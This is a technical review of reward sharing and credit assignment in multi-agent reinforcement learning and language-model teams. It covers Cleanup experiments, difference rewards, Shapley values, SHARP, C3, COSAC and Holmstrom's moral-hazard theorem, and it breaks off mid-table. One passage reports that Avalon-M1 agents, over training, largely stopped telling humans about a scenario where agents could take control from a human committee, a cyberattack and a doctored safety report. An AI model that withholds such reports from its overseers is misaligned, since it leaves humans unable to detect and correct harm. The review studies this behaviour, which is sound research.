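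This analysis also differs from the experiment, where the training reward averages over all five teammates or all 25 agents rather than over a pair, so each agent's share of the benefit is much smaller. Cooperating with a known teammate changes the training reward by −ψc + φ(b − c)/5 + ω(b − c)/25. With c = 1, an agent with 0.2 on self and 0.8 on its team gains 0.44 by cooperating, while an agent with 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the population loses about 0.07. This fits the results, since agents with a little weight on self cooperated more when the rest was on the team than on the population.

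Incentives can't explain the cooperation with outsiders, because an agent trained on the team mean loses c/5 each time it cooperates with one. Radke and colleagues suggest that steadier rewards and the good results of cooperating with teammates pushed the agents towards cooperating in general. If so, cooperating with outsiders is a habit left over from learning, and a designer shouldn't count on it lasting.

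### Too many cleaners

The same researchers then trained three teams of two agents on Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. They ran each of the 21 combinations of weights eight times. Agents trained only on their own reward did worst. Agents that shared everything did better, but agents trained with several other combinations beat them by about 30 per cent or more.

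| Weight on self, team, population | Mean reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | fewer than two full-time cleaners |

Under full sharing, each agent receives a sixth of every apple. The two pickers collected over 700 apples each, and the four cleaners received enough from them that they never learned to pick. When each agent instead puts a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the population's average, an apple it picks itself is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6, or a third, which is twice as much as under full sharing. An apple that someone else picks is worth 0.13. This change was enough to get two of the cleaners to start picking, while the other two still received enough reward from the pickers to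 go on cleaning.

Sharing reward mainly within pairs led to the same division of work. In two of the three pairs, one agent cleaned and the other picked apples. When the self weight rose to 0.4, only one pair divided the work properly, and an agent in another pair tried to pick apples while relying on the first pair's cleaner.

The descriptions of who did what come from one typical run for each setting. For the better weights, the description gives four pickers about 600 apples each, which would mean 400 per agent and not 305.5, so the run shown probably did better than most of the eight. The weights moved in steps of 0.2, so we don't know how the agents would have done with 0.9 or 0.95 on the population.

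A weight that works in Cleanup may be wrong elsewhere. In pass-or-shoot with six players, A passes only if w is above 0.9, so A would still shoot at 0.8, the weight that gave the best reward in Cleanup.

### Letting agents learn their own weights

Trying 21 combinations eight times each takes a lot of compute, and the best one may change as the agents improve. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) lets each agent adjust its own weights. One policy plays the game. A second, slower policy takes as input the reward the agent received over the last 96 episodes, then changes the weights by 0.2 or leaves them as they are. Because teammates can now have different weights, each agent contributes to the shared pools in proportion to its weight on them and receives a share in the same proportion.

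In Cleanup, six agents that started with full sharing reached a mean reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed fixed at full sharing. Agents with fixed weights entirely on their two-player team did better still. Each figure is an average of only four runs. This set-up used a newer version of the training software, and full sharing produced three cleaners and three pickers instead of four cleaners and two pickers. In the run that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, one of the three cleaners put some weight on itself and its team for a period, then became a picker halfway through the run.

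A weakness of their scheme is that the slower policy also tries to maximise the agent's own training reward, which gives pickers a reason to share less. Suppose three of the six agents pick one apple each and everyone shares fully, so that each agent receives 0.5. If one picker moves 0.2 of its weight to itself, its reward rises to about 0.59, at the expense of the others. A cleaner that made the same change would receive less. The pickers could therefore keep reducing what they share until the cleaners have no reason to clean. That did not happen in these four runs, but the method does not rule it out.

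Giving agents different weights can help a team if the designer assigns them well. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact example with two agents that each choose a number. The team does best when the numbers are a set distance apart and centred on zero. Each agent also learns from two guiding rewards, one for choosing a number near +1 and one for a number near −1. If both agents weight the guiding rewards in the same way, the best team return they can reach is −1.5625. With suitable different weights they reach −1.5, but if they swap those weights the return falls to −1.75. Similarly, a striker and a defender in football might need different weights, and swapping them could be worse than giving both players the same weights.

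### Adjusting the update only when goals conflict

A fixed blend trades individual reward against team reward at every update, even when one policy change would improve both. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) treats those updates separately. Each agent computes one gradient that would raise its own expected return and another that would raise the group's average return. If their inner product is zero or positive, the goals do not conflict, and the agent follows a weighted sum of the gradients.

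If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a step that helps one goal hurts the other. The agent then takes the gradient for whichever goal has the lower expected return and removes the part that would reduce the other. Suppose an agent's own gradient is (1, 0), the group's is (−1, 1), and the agent is earning less than the group average. The method gives a step of (0.5, 0.5), which raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's unchanged. An equal blend of the two gradients would give (0, 0.5), which helps the group but not the agent.

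Kim and Sycara prove that small enough steps of this kind don't reduce either return, and that the gap between the two returns shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen in practice. The proof also covers changes to only one agent's parameters, but in training all the agents change at once, and one agent's step can lower another's return.

They tested the method with four runs per setting and measured fairness by the rewards the agents collected themselves, before sharing. The credo experiments instead measured equality after sharing, so full sharing counted as perfectly equal by definition. In a four-agent Cleanup, agents trained on the group average split into a cleaner with almost no apples and a picker with most of them. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.56. With the new method it was 0.22, and the average return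 was about as high. A plain weighted sum of the same two gradients, without the rule for conflicts, lowered the coefficient to 0.27, so the rule accounts for only a small part of the gain in fairness.

An earlier method adjusts gradients to draw agents towards stable points of the group's objective. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) reports that this method outperformed the others tested in both Cleanup and Harvest, a game in which agents must avoid over-picking apples. In Kim and Sycara's version of Cleanup, the same method did not learn successfully. Both sets of researchers compared their own method with others that they had set up themselves, so a designer should repeat the comparison on their own game.

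Equalizing individual returns is a sensible aim when each agent's reward goes to a different owner, but a poor one for a football team whose players are each rewarded for their own goals, because it would push the goalkeeper to score as often as the striker.

### Whether selfishness helps or just makes learning easier

Radke and colleagues conclude from Cleanup that a certain amount of personal striving is good for the whole system. Under full sharing, though, no agent can raise its own training reward without raising everyone's, and the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, so the result doesn't mean that slightly selfish agents have better incentives. The four cleaners would each have received more if two of them had started picking apples, so they had an incentive to change but failed to learn to do so.

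Willis and colleagues saw a starker failure of this kind in the seven-agent Commons Harvest, where the group collected less than a single agent trained alone, even with full sharing. All seven would have been better off if one had picked apples as the lone agent did and the other six had stayed out of its way.

The explanation Radke and colleagues favour is also about learning. The more agents share a reward, the harder it is for each to tell what its own actions contributed. Radke and Tilbury give two reasons. First, an agent in a large group receives some reward at most steps whatever it does. If each of N agents has a chance p of earning something at a given step, the group's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N (they print 1 − p^N, but the conclusion is the same). With p = 0.05, that is 26 per cent for six agents and 72 per cent for 25. Second, an agent's share of any one reward shrinks as the group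 grows. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, found that large teams did worse than smaller ones and gave the same explanation.

One of the five highest-scoring combinations in Cleanup supports this reading, because it put no weight on self. Its agents shared all their reward within their pair and none outside it. Like the slightly selfish agents, they had a stronger link between their own actions and their reward.

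The size of the benefit from stopping short of full sharing is less certain. When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had already learned the game alone, the best results came at the estimated self-interest level (w of about 0.88 in Cleanup and 0.83 in Commons Harvest) rather than at full sharing. But when they started from selfish groups and increased sharing step by step, the differences between these weights and slightly higher ones were not statistically significant. In Cleanup, for example, total reward was 4,613 at w = 0.88 and 4,313 at w = 0.96, with a standard deviation of more than 400 between runs.

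Other teams have learned to divide their work without any individual reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team of language models on a single collective signal, and the agents still learn distinct roles and a hierarchy. It also cites earlier work in which agents with shared policy parameters divided their labour in a game of hide-and-seek, and in which similar agents trained on team reward alone matched more elaborate methods in the video game StarCraft. These results show that agents can specialise without individual reward, at least for some agents and amounts of training. They don't establish that full sharing is the best weight, since a little individual reward might have sped up the learning.

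To find out which explanation applies, a designer has to change who receives the reward and nothing else. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses such a control in a game where two cooks prepare food together. When a cook places an ingredient, the original reward gives 4.5 to that cook and 1.5 to the partner. The control gives all 6 to the cook who placed it, so the team's total stays the same.

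None of these studies tested whether full sharing can sustain a good arrangement that it failed to find. A designer could test this by taking the six Cleanup agents that had learned to work as two cleaners and four pickers, raising w to 1, and continuing training. If the agents kept their roles, it would be enough to start w low and raise it during training. If they drifted back to four cleaners, the signal under full sharing would be too weak even to maintain what they had learned. The designer could then keep some weight on individual reward, with w still high enough that players keep passing, or estimate each agent's contribution directly and reward that instead.

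## Crediting each agent for its contribution

A fully shared reward removes conflicts of interest between teammates, but it carries little information about what any one player did. Suppose a soccer team scores three goals while its left back stands idle. The left back gets the same reward of 3 as its teammates, so training makes standing idle slightly more likely. After a match without goals, training makes it slightly less likely. It takes many matches for these effects to cancel out and for the small benefit of defending to show.

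Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, distinguish two properties that a good reward needs. It should be aligned, meaning that any change of action that raises an agent's own reward also raises the team's result. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mainly on the agent's own actions. A fully shared reward is aligned, but in a large team it is not learnable.

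### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Wolpert and Tumer's answer is the difference reward, which they named "wonderful life utility". It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is the team's result, a is the list of all agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as standing still. The second term is counterfactual because it describes a match that never took place.

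Dᵢ is aligned with G because agent i's action doesn't appear in the second term of Dᵢ. If agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, that term stays the same, so Dᵢ rises or falls by exactly as much as G does. The noise also shrinks, because anything the agent had no influence on appears in both terms and cancels. For example, if two forwards would have scored with or without the left back, the left back gets no credit for the goal.

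In the simplified calculation from the previous section, a player in a team of five needed five times as many samples under full sharing as with individual reward. A difference reward would remove the need for those extra samples and still give the player a reason to pass, as long as the counterfactual match keeps the same random outcomes for everyone else.

The guarantee holds only when one agent changes its behavior at a time. If two defenders both move to cover the same gap, each may have correctly expected a gain from moving alone, but together they leave another gap open. Difference rewards also have the same equilibria as the shared reward, so a team can still get stuck in an arrangement that only a joint change would improve.

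In one test by Wolpert and colleagues, each of 20 agents put an item in a bin, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, compared with 7.8 for agents with the shared reward.

In pass-or-shoot, the team expects 0.5 goals when A passes. Without A, B never gets the ball and the team scores nothing, so A's difference reward is 0.5. Without B, A would shoot and score 0.3, so B's difference reward is 0.2. The two rewards add up to 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the team produced. This surplus arises because the 0.2 gained by passing instead of shooting depends on both players, and each gets full credit for it. Rewards in a simulator cost no money, but someone paying the agents real money would have to cover the extra 0.2.

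### What "without the agent" means

B's difference reward is 0.2 only if we assume that A would notice B's absence and shoot. The formula as written keeps A's action fixed, so A would pass to nobody, B's difference reward would be 0.5, and the total would be 1. B has the same reason to shoot well in both versions, because neither counterfactual depends on B's shot, but they give very different estimates of B's contribution.

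A's credit raises another problem, because B shoots only because A passed. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* handles such knock-on effects by resetting everything the agent's action affected and leaving the rest unchanged. For A, this means removing both the pass and B's shot, which gives the counterfactual of 0 used above.

The designer also has to choose the default action. Three reasonable choices for A give these rewards:

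| Default for A | Counterfactual result | Reward for passing | Reward for shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the ball | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shoots | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Passes half the time, shoots half the time | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Passing is better by 0.2 in every row, which is the amount the team gains. The last row compares A's action with its average behaviour, assuming A currently passes half the time. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this version "aristocrat utility". Under mild approximations, it gives the clearest signal of any difference reward, but the average can be difficult to compute.

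The default doesn't change which action is best, but it can greatly change how fast agents learn. Wolpert and colleagues had 100 agents each choose three of four music formats, where each agent's satisfaction depended on its neighbours' choices and on prices. The agents did more than 100 times better when the default was "choose every format" than when it was "choose none". The "choose none" default is essentially the Groves mechanism, which economists use to encourage truthful reporting. Choosing every format is closer to what the agents did, so it probably cancelled more of the noise.

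An exact counterfactual requires knowing every agent's state and action, and how they combine into the team's result. *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) tested an approximation that needs less information. Each simulated rover learned to predict the team's result from its own state and action alone, then subtracted its prediction for a default state and action. With 10 rovers, this method performed 23 per cent better than the shared reward and reached 88 per cent of the performance of exact difference rewards. With 100 rovers, it performed 49 per cent better than the shared reward but reached only 79 per cent of the exact version's performance.

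If the counterfactual is only estimated, an agent's reward is no longer guaranteed to align with the team's result. In a million random situations, the rovers' estimates matched the direction of change in the team's result 94 per cent of the time with ten rovers and 78 per cent with 100. It is also unclear why the estimates helped so much, because each rover subtracted a single, slowly changing number, which can't cancel the effect of what the other rovers did at a particular moment.

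### Shapley values and their price

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the team's result into credits that add up to exactly that result. Each member's credit is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all possible orders of joining. If A joins first, it adds 0.3 by shooting, and B then adds 0.2. If B joins first, it adds nothing, and A then adds 0.5. The averages are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, which add up to the team's 0.5.

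For a team of n agents, with v(S) as the result that a subgroup S would achieve, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subgroup S that leaves out agent i. Eleven players can form 2,048 subgroups, counting the empty one and the full team, whereas difference rewards need only the full team and eleven versions with one player missing. Many of the subgroups are also situations the players never trained for. A goalkeeper and two midfielders facing eleven opponents might do badly because nobody taught them that game, which says little about their value to the full side.

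Shapley values handle agents that duplicate each other's work better than difference rewards do. If two agents both find a fact their team needs, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of 0. The Shapley value gives each agent half the credit for finding it.

However, a Shapley value can reward the wrong behaviour. The figure of 0.4 assumes that A passes when B is there and shoots when B isn't. Suppose instead that A's policy can't depend on whether B is there. If A always passes, it scores nothing alone and the pair scores 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.25. If A always shoots, it gets 0.3 whether it arrives first or second. An agent trained on its Shapley value would shoot, although the team does better when A passes. This happens because the Shapley value gives half its weight to how well A plays alone, which the designer doesn't care about. A difference reward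 avoids the problem because it gives A 0.5 for passing and 0.3 for shooting.

### Learned credit and the StarCraft results

In long games with many actions, researchers have tried to learn each agent's credit instead of computing it. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, 2018) trains a central network, called a critic, to predict the team's return for every action one agent could take while the others' actions stay fixed. The agent's credit is the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction over its possible actions, as in the last row of the table above. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a critic has to cover every combination of the agents' actions, which means 100 billion combinations for eleven players with ten actions each.

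Value decomposition assigns credit without an explicit counterfactual. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) write the team's predicted return as a sum of one value per agent, and each agent picks the action with its own highest value. QMIX allows more flexible combinations, provided that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Both have trouble when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. For example, if agent A's pass works only when it goes the way agent B runs, a pass to the left has no fixed value. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) raises the same objection for language models, because a message that helps in one context can do harm in another.

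The StarCraft agents in the previous section matched these methods using team reward alone. Those agents, from 2020 and 2022 studies that *Avalon-M1* cites, used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy.

Accurate credit may still be useful. COMA, VDN and QMIX all rely on learned estimates of it, and a poor estimate may be no better than the noise it replaces. A simulator can also produce enough games to average out the noise, but designers can't rely on that when runs are slow and expensive, as they often are with language models.

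### Masking a worker's answer

The most direct use of counterfactual credit in a team of language models is SHARP, which *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced in February. In SHARP, a planner splits a question into subtasks and passes them to workers that search the web or run code. The same model plays every role. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × team outcome + 0.9 × own credit + 0.1 × tool use

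The team outcome is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The last term rewards valid use of tools. To compute a worker's credit, SHARP hides the worker's contribution, gets a new final answer, and subtracts the new outcome from the original one. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero.

Although the "S" in SHARP stands for Shapley, the method uses a difference reward, because it only removes one worker at a time from the full team. After training, hiding a worker's contribution improved the outcome for 4.4 per cent of workers' calls, made it worse for 13.0 per cent and made no difference for the rest. The paper suggests that many of the calls that made no difference were redundant. Some may have come from workers that found the same useful fact, and a true Shapley value would have given each of those workers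 some credit.

On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method that uses only the shared outcome. That 1.75-point lead is a fairer measure than the paper's headline gain of 14.05 per cent, which compares SHARP with the average of four multi-agent baselines, one of them untrained. The clearest evidence that individual credit helps comes from MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. The score was 47.0 with no individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both. But the test set has only 200 questions, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

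Computing credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. In return, the trained team used about 9 per cent fewer tokens per question.

A published example shows how credit assignment can fail when the team outcome is scored incorrectly. A team of agents was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. One worker found, correctly, that there were no formal parties at the time, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker's finding was hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, so the benchmark must have counted "Democratic-Republican" as correct. More precise credit would have penalized the worker's correct finding more reliably.

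### Re-running from the same point

Hiding a worker's message also makes its teammates react to an empty message, which they would rarely see in practice. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this approach because the worker's credit then depends partly on that reaction. This shifts the credit of every message the worker might have written by the same amount, so its best message still ranks first, but comparisons between workers become unreliable.

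The C3 method returns to the moment before an agent wrote its message, has that agent write several alternatives, and runs the rest of the team to the end for each one. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others. This estimate is unbiased if the designer can restore everything the later agents depend on, including messages, tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. In football, this would require a simulator that can save and reload the full state of a match.

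Chen and colleagues tested how well different methods ranked the alternatives by comparing them with a reference based on longer sets of re-runs. With four re-runs per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic. This supports the suspicion that learned credit is often poor, at least for language models.

A two-agent team trained with C3 on mathematics, with messages limited to 512 tokens, solved 82.8 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5 per cent for a method that gave both agents the same score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5 per cent and the shared score 89.0, but the model had solved 88.5 per cent before training. Much of the gain under the tighter limit may therefore have come from learning to fit answers within it. Under the longer limit, training on the shared score later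 broke down completely, while training with C3 did not.

Re-running is less informative in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for the first agent's messages in half and compared how the messages ranked in each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents but only 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first agent in the longer chain merely restated the problem, so its wording barely affected the result. Even an unbiased method needs a great many runs to measure an effect that small.

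### One reward for a whole organisation

*Avalon-M1*, by contrast, does not try to work out which agent contributed what. One language model with 120 billion parameters plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists that the chief executive can hire. The agents share a workspace and a message board, and can read one another's full records. For each task, the researchers run 16 attempts, add up all the reward in each and compare each total with the others. Every token that any agent wrote in an attempt then gets the same training signal. The closest the method comes to treating agents individually is a filter that excludes certain faulty text, such as endless repetition, from training.

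Two other parts of the design encourage teamwork. A penalty for hiring fewer agents than the budget allows pushes the model to practise in groups. A time limit, which rises from two hours to just over five during training, makes it worthwhile to divide the work. Training ran for 200 steps on 147 kinds of task.

Over those steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks across all team sizes rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The average includes agents working alone, so some of the gain is ordinary improvement in the model. But the organisations also changed how they worked. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent. One would expect a collective reward to encourage such help.

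The most striking result is on IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a set of olympiad-style proofs, where the trained model scored 23.8 per cent alone and 39.0 per cent as an organisation with a budget of eight hires. Smaller organisations scored higher, at 43.7 per cent with two hires and 45.2 per cent with four. Across all 16 benchmarks, organisations with eight hires scored an average of 3.6 points more than a single agent. They did better on 12 of the benchmarks, but worse on two of the three coding benchmarks.

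Most of this gain came from more computation. When a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had been ahead, and it scored 38.8 per cent on the proofs. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

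These comparisons show that a single collective signal is enough to train a useful organisation, but not that individual credit would have been worse, because the researchers never trained a version with it. They also acknowledge that their method needs large batches to overcome the noise and might not extend to hundreds of agents.

Training on a collective reward didn't make the agents more cooperative in general. In a public goods game, where agents decide how much to put into a shared pot, contributions peaked at step 100 at 81 per cent of what agents had, fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90 per cent throughout. In a stag hunt, where everyone does best if enough agents take a risk together, the share taking the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent.

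A more worrying change concerned human oversight. The researchers ran three scenarios in which agents could take control from a human committee, sign a doctored safety report or join other agents in a cyberattack. Agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two of the scenarios they largely stopped telling humans about the problem:

| Scenario | Reporting at step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
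| Taking control | 100% of runs | at most 7% from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150 |
| Doctored safety report | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |

The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it. If they are right, crediting agents individually would not restore reporting, because a report that leaves the task score unchanged earns a difference reward of zero, and one that leads a human to stop the task might earn a negative reward. The designer would have to include reporting in the measure of team welfare.

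### When individual credit is worth computing

A rough calculation shows why shared reward is hard to improve on. Under the earlier assumption of equal, independent noise, each of eleven players needs eleven times as many matches with a shared reward as with a perfect difference reward. But computing the difference reward by replaying the match without each player means simulating twelve matches instead of one, which roughly cancels out the savings. Individual credit is worthwhile when a replay takes much less computation than a full match, for instance because it covers only the few seconds after a decision, or when the designer can estimate the counterfactual without a replay.

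Deshmukh and colleagues tested this trade-off with teams whose members each chose one of four actions in turn. Their method, COSAC, uses a regression to estimate how much each agent's action adds to the team reward, then uses the agents' current policies to work out how later agents would respond if that agent acted differently. It needs no extra reward evaluations. They compared it with a shared reward and with C3, giving each method the same number of reward evaluations. The figures below measure how much reward the team lost while learning, so lower is better.

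| Number of agents | Shared reward | Estimated credit (COSAC) | Re-run credit (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

Sharing the reward worked best for two agents, and COSAC worked best for larger teams. C3 did worst at every team size because its re-runs used up evaluations that the other methods spent on further updates. That ranking could reverse where evaluations take few resources and a re-run can skip most of the work, as in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

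The evidence for COSAC is weaker in teams of language models. In a four-agent programming team, agents learned faster with COSAC than with a shared reward, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.051) and one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 per cent of the gain. Both methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 comparisons. In a team answering science questions, COSAC's advantage was clearest when the reward depended on agents agreeing on the right answer.

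Estimated credit can also do harm if it leaves out how actions combine. In a two-agent game where the reward depended only on whether the agents' choices matched in a certain way, COSAC's basic version lost more reward than sharing did (0.144 against 0.104). Adding a term for each pair of actions cut the loss to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly with team size. A less demanding alternative, used in one of the methods that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys, is to have a language model read the record of a run and judge each agent's contribution, but this does not guarantee alignment.

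For a simulated football team, it is therefore sensible to start with shared reward and add individual credit only for players that fail to learn. If the left back is still idle after long training, the designer can save the state of the match before each opposing attack and replay the attack with the left back standing still. The difference in goals conceded gives the left back a clear individual signal, and each replay takes a few seconds of simulation.

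## Dividing a fixed prize when effort is costly or information private

A simulator can give the left back any reward, but prize money is limited. If a tournament pays the winning team a fixed sum and the players belong to different owners, paying one owner more leaves less for the others. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) gives the central economic result on this problem. It considers a team in which everyone can see the total output but nobody can see how hard each member worked. If the members divide all of the output among themselves, a condition called budget balance, no rule for dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

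### Five members with equal shares

Suppose a team has five members, its output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs the member a²/2. The cost might be battery charge for a robot or computing time for a language-model agent. The surplus is the output minus everyone's costs. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs a, so the surplus is highest when every member exerts an effort of 1. Output is then 5, costs are 2.5 and the surplus is 2.5.

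With equal shares, a member gets only a fifth of what its extra effort produces, so it stops at an effort of 0.2. The team's output is then 1, its total effort cost is 0.1 and the surplus is 0.9. Each member ends up with 0.18 instead of the 0.5 it would get if all five worked fully. But if its four teammates work fully, a member can cut its own effort from 1 to 0.2, which lowers its pay by 0.16 and its effort cost by 0.48.

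Unequal fractions don't help. Each member's effort equals its fraction, so total effort is always 1, and the total cost is lowest when the fractions are equal. Adding members doesn't help much. With n members and equal fractions, the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), which never reaches 1, while the efficient surplus is n/2. For eleven members, the surplus is about 0.95 and the efficient surplus is 5.5.

There is some evidence of the same loss among human workers. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fitted a model to the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams, and used it to estimate how far the mine's profit fell short of what a fully informed employer could have earned. Nobody could observe this shortfall directly. In the model, two thirds of it came from incentives and free riding within teams, and the rest from the simple form of the bonus.

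### Why no other division works

Holmstrom's theorem covers all rules for dividing output, including fixed fractions, pay that jumps when the team reaches a target, and fines that some members pay to others. The lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) begin with a short argument labeled a fake proof. At the efficient effort, a little more effort adds exactly as much to output as it costs. A member will choose that effort only if the extra effort also raises the member's pay by exactly its cost. So each member's pay must rise by 1 whenever output rises by 1. Five members would then need 5 more in pay, but there is only 1 more to divide.

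The gap in this argument is that it assumes pay changes smoothly with output. A rule that pays a bonus at an output of exactly 5 has no slope at that point, and a designer might want just such a rule. Border's full proof therefore compares whole drops in pay instead of slopes:

1. Start with everyone at the efficient effort, and let one member cut its effort by just enough to lower output by a small amount ε.
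2. To deter the cut, that member's pay must fall by at least the cost it saves.
3. Output falls by ε whoever made the cut, so nobody can tell who it was. The rule therefore has to lower every member's pay by at least what that member would have saved.
4. Total pay must then fall by at least the sum of all n possible savings.
5. Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly ε.
6. At the efficient effort, each possible saving is close to ε when ε is small, so ε would have to be at least about nε. That is impossible for a team of two or more.

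In the example, a member that lowers its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095. To deter all five members, total pay would have to fall by 0.475, but the team has only 0.1 less to divide.

The proof holds only if members can adjust their effort in small steps. If instead each member must either do nothing or work, which adds 1 to output at a cost of 0.15 to that member, equal shares are enough to make everyone work, because a fifth of the added output is 0.2, more than the cost.

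Even when no division is efficient, some are better than others. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) studies two rival teams whose members fight separate battles. Each team's manager divides a fixed prize among the members, which the team gets only if it wins overall. The managers give larger shares to members whose battles are close, likely to decide the contest, and strongly affected by effort. Both managers choose the same proportions, even if their budgets and their members' costs differ. In a football team, a defender facing an evenly matched striker would get a larger share than one whose opponent rarely gets the ball.

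### Paying only for full output

The proof fails if total pay can fall by more than output does. Suppose an outsider collects whatever the team produces, pays each member 0.8 if output reaches 5, and pays nothing otherwise. If the other four exert an effort of 1, the fifth gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by doing the same. With any less effort it gets no pay, so it can do no better than 0. Full effort is therefore an equilibrium, with 4 going to the members and 1 to the outsider. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are partly separate from the workers, since an owner can run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget.

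The scheme has other equilibria, though. In one, all five members do nothing, because a member acting alone would need an effort of 5, at a cost of 12.5, to earn 0.8. This is the more likely result for learners that start with low effort. A small increase brings them no bonus and a small decrease lowers their cost, so trial and error leads them to zero. In another equilibrium, one member does nothing and collects 0.8, while each of the others exerts 1.25 and is left with about 0.02.

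Luck causes more trouble. Suppose it adds between −1 and 1 to output, with every value equally likely. A team that works fully now misses the target half the time, so each member expects a bonus of 0.4 for effort that costs 0.5, and would do better to quit. A bonus of 2 makes full effort an equilibrium again, but the outsider then owes 10 whenever the team succeeds, although the team produces at most 6. The outsider breaks even on average only because it keeps all the output when the team fails. Football results depend heavily on luck, so a bonus for winning would often punish players who had done everything right.

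The outsider may also prefer the team to fail. If output doesn't depend on luck, the outsider keeps 1 when all five members work. If one member does nothing, output is 4, nobody gets a bonus, and the outsider keeps all 4. The idle member loses only 0.3, so the outsider could easily bribe it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that a manager who collects forfeited output has an interest in low output. Removing the manager doesn't solve the problem, because if the team narrowly missed its target, all the members would want to cancel the contract and share the output.

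A bonus works better when the person funding it wants the work done. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (Marsh and Ranchal-Pedrosa, 2026) analyses computer networks in which a task is complete once enough members have submitted a piece of work. A group of members might profit from delaying completion. The sender, who benefits from the task, sets aside a bounty to be divided equally among all the pieces that could arrive by the deadline. If the task finishes late, the sender gets the bounty back but loses the benefit of having the work done on time.

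Suppose ten pieces can arrive by the deadline, each earns a fee of 1, and a group can gain 9 from a delay. For each piece it withholds, the group loses the fee and a tenth of the bounty. If the task needs all ten pieces, withholding one delays it, so the bounty must be at least 80 to deter the group. If the task needs only eight, the group has to withhold three, and a bounty of 20 is enough. This assumes that the group earns no extra fees after the deadline. The problem is easier than Holmstrom's because everyone can check who submitted what.

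### Punishment by lottery

Rasmusen found a way to keep the budget balanced when members are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a lower average income to avoid a gamble. If output falls short, the team draws lots. Under a "scapegoat" contract, the team punishes one random member and the others share the output. Under a "massacre" contract, one random member takes everything and the others are punished. The money stays in the team, but slacking is unattractive to risk-averse members because it exposes them to the lottery.

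Suppose each member of the five-member team values an income of s at 2√s, so each extra unit of income matters less than the one before. The efficient effort is still 1. The contracts impose no fines, so the worst punishment is to receive nothing.

| If output falls below 5 | Value of working | Value of the best shirking |
|---|---|---|
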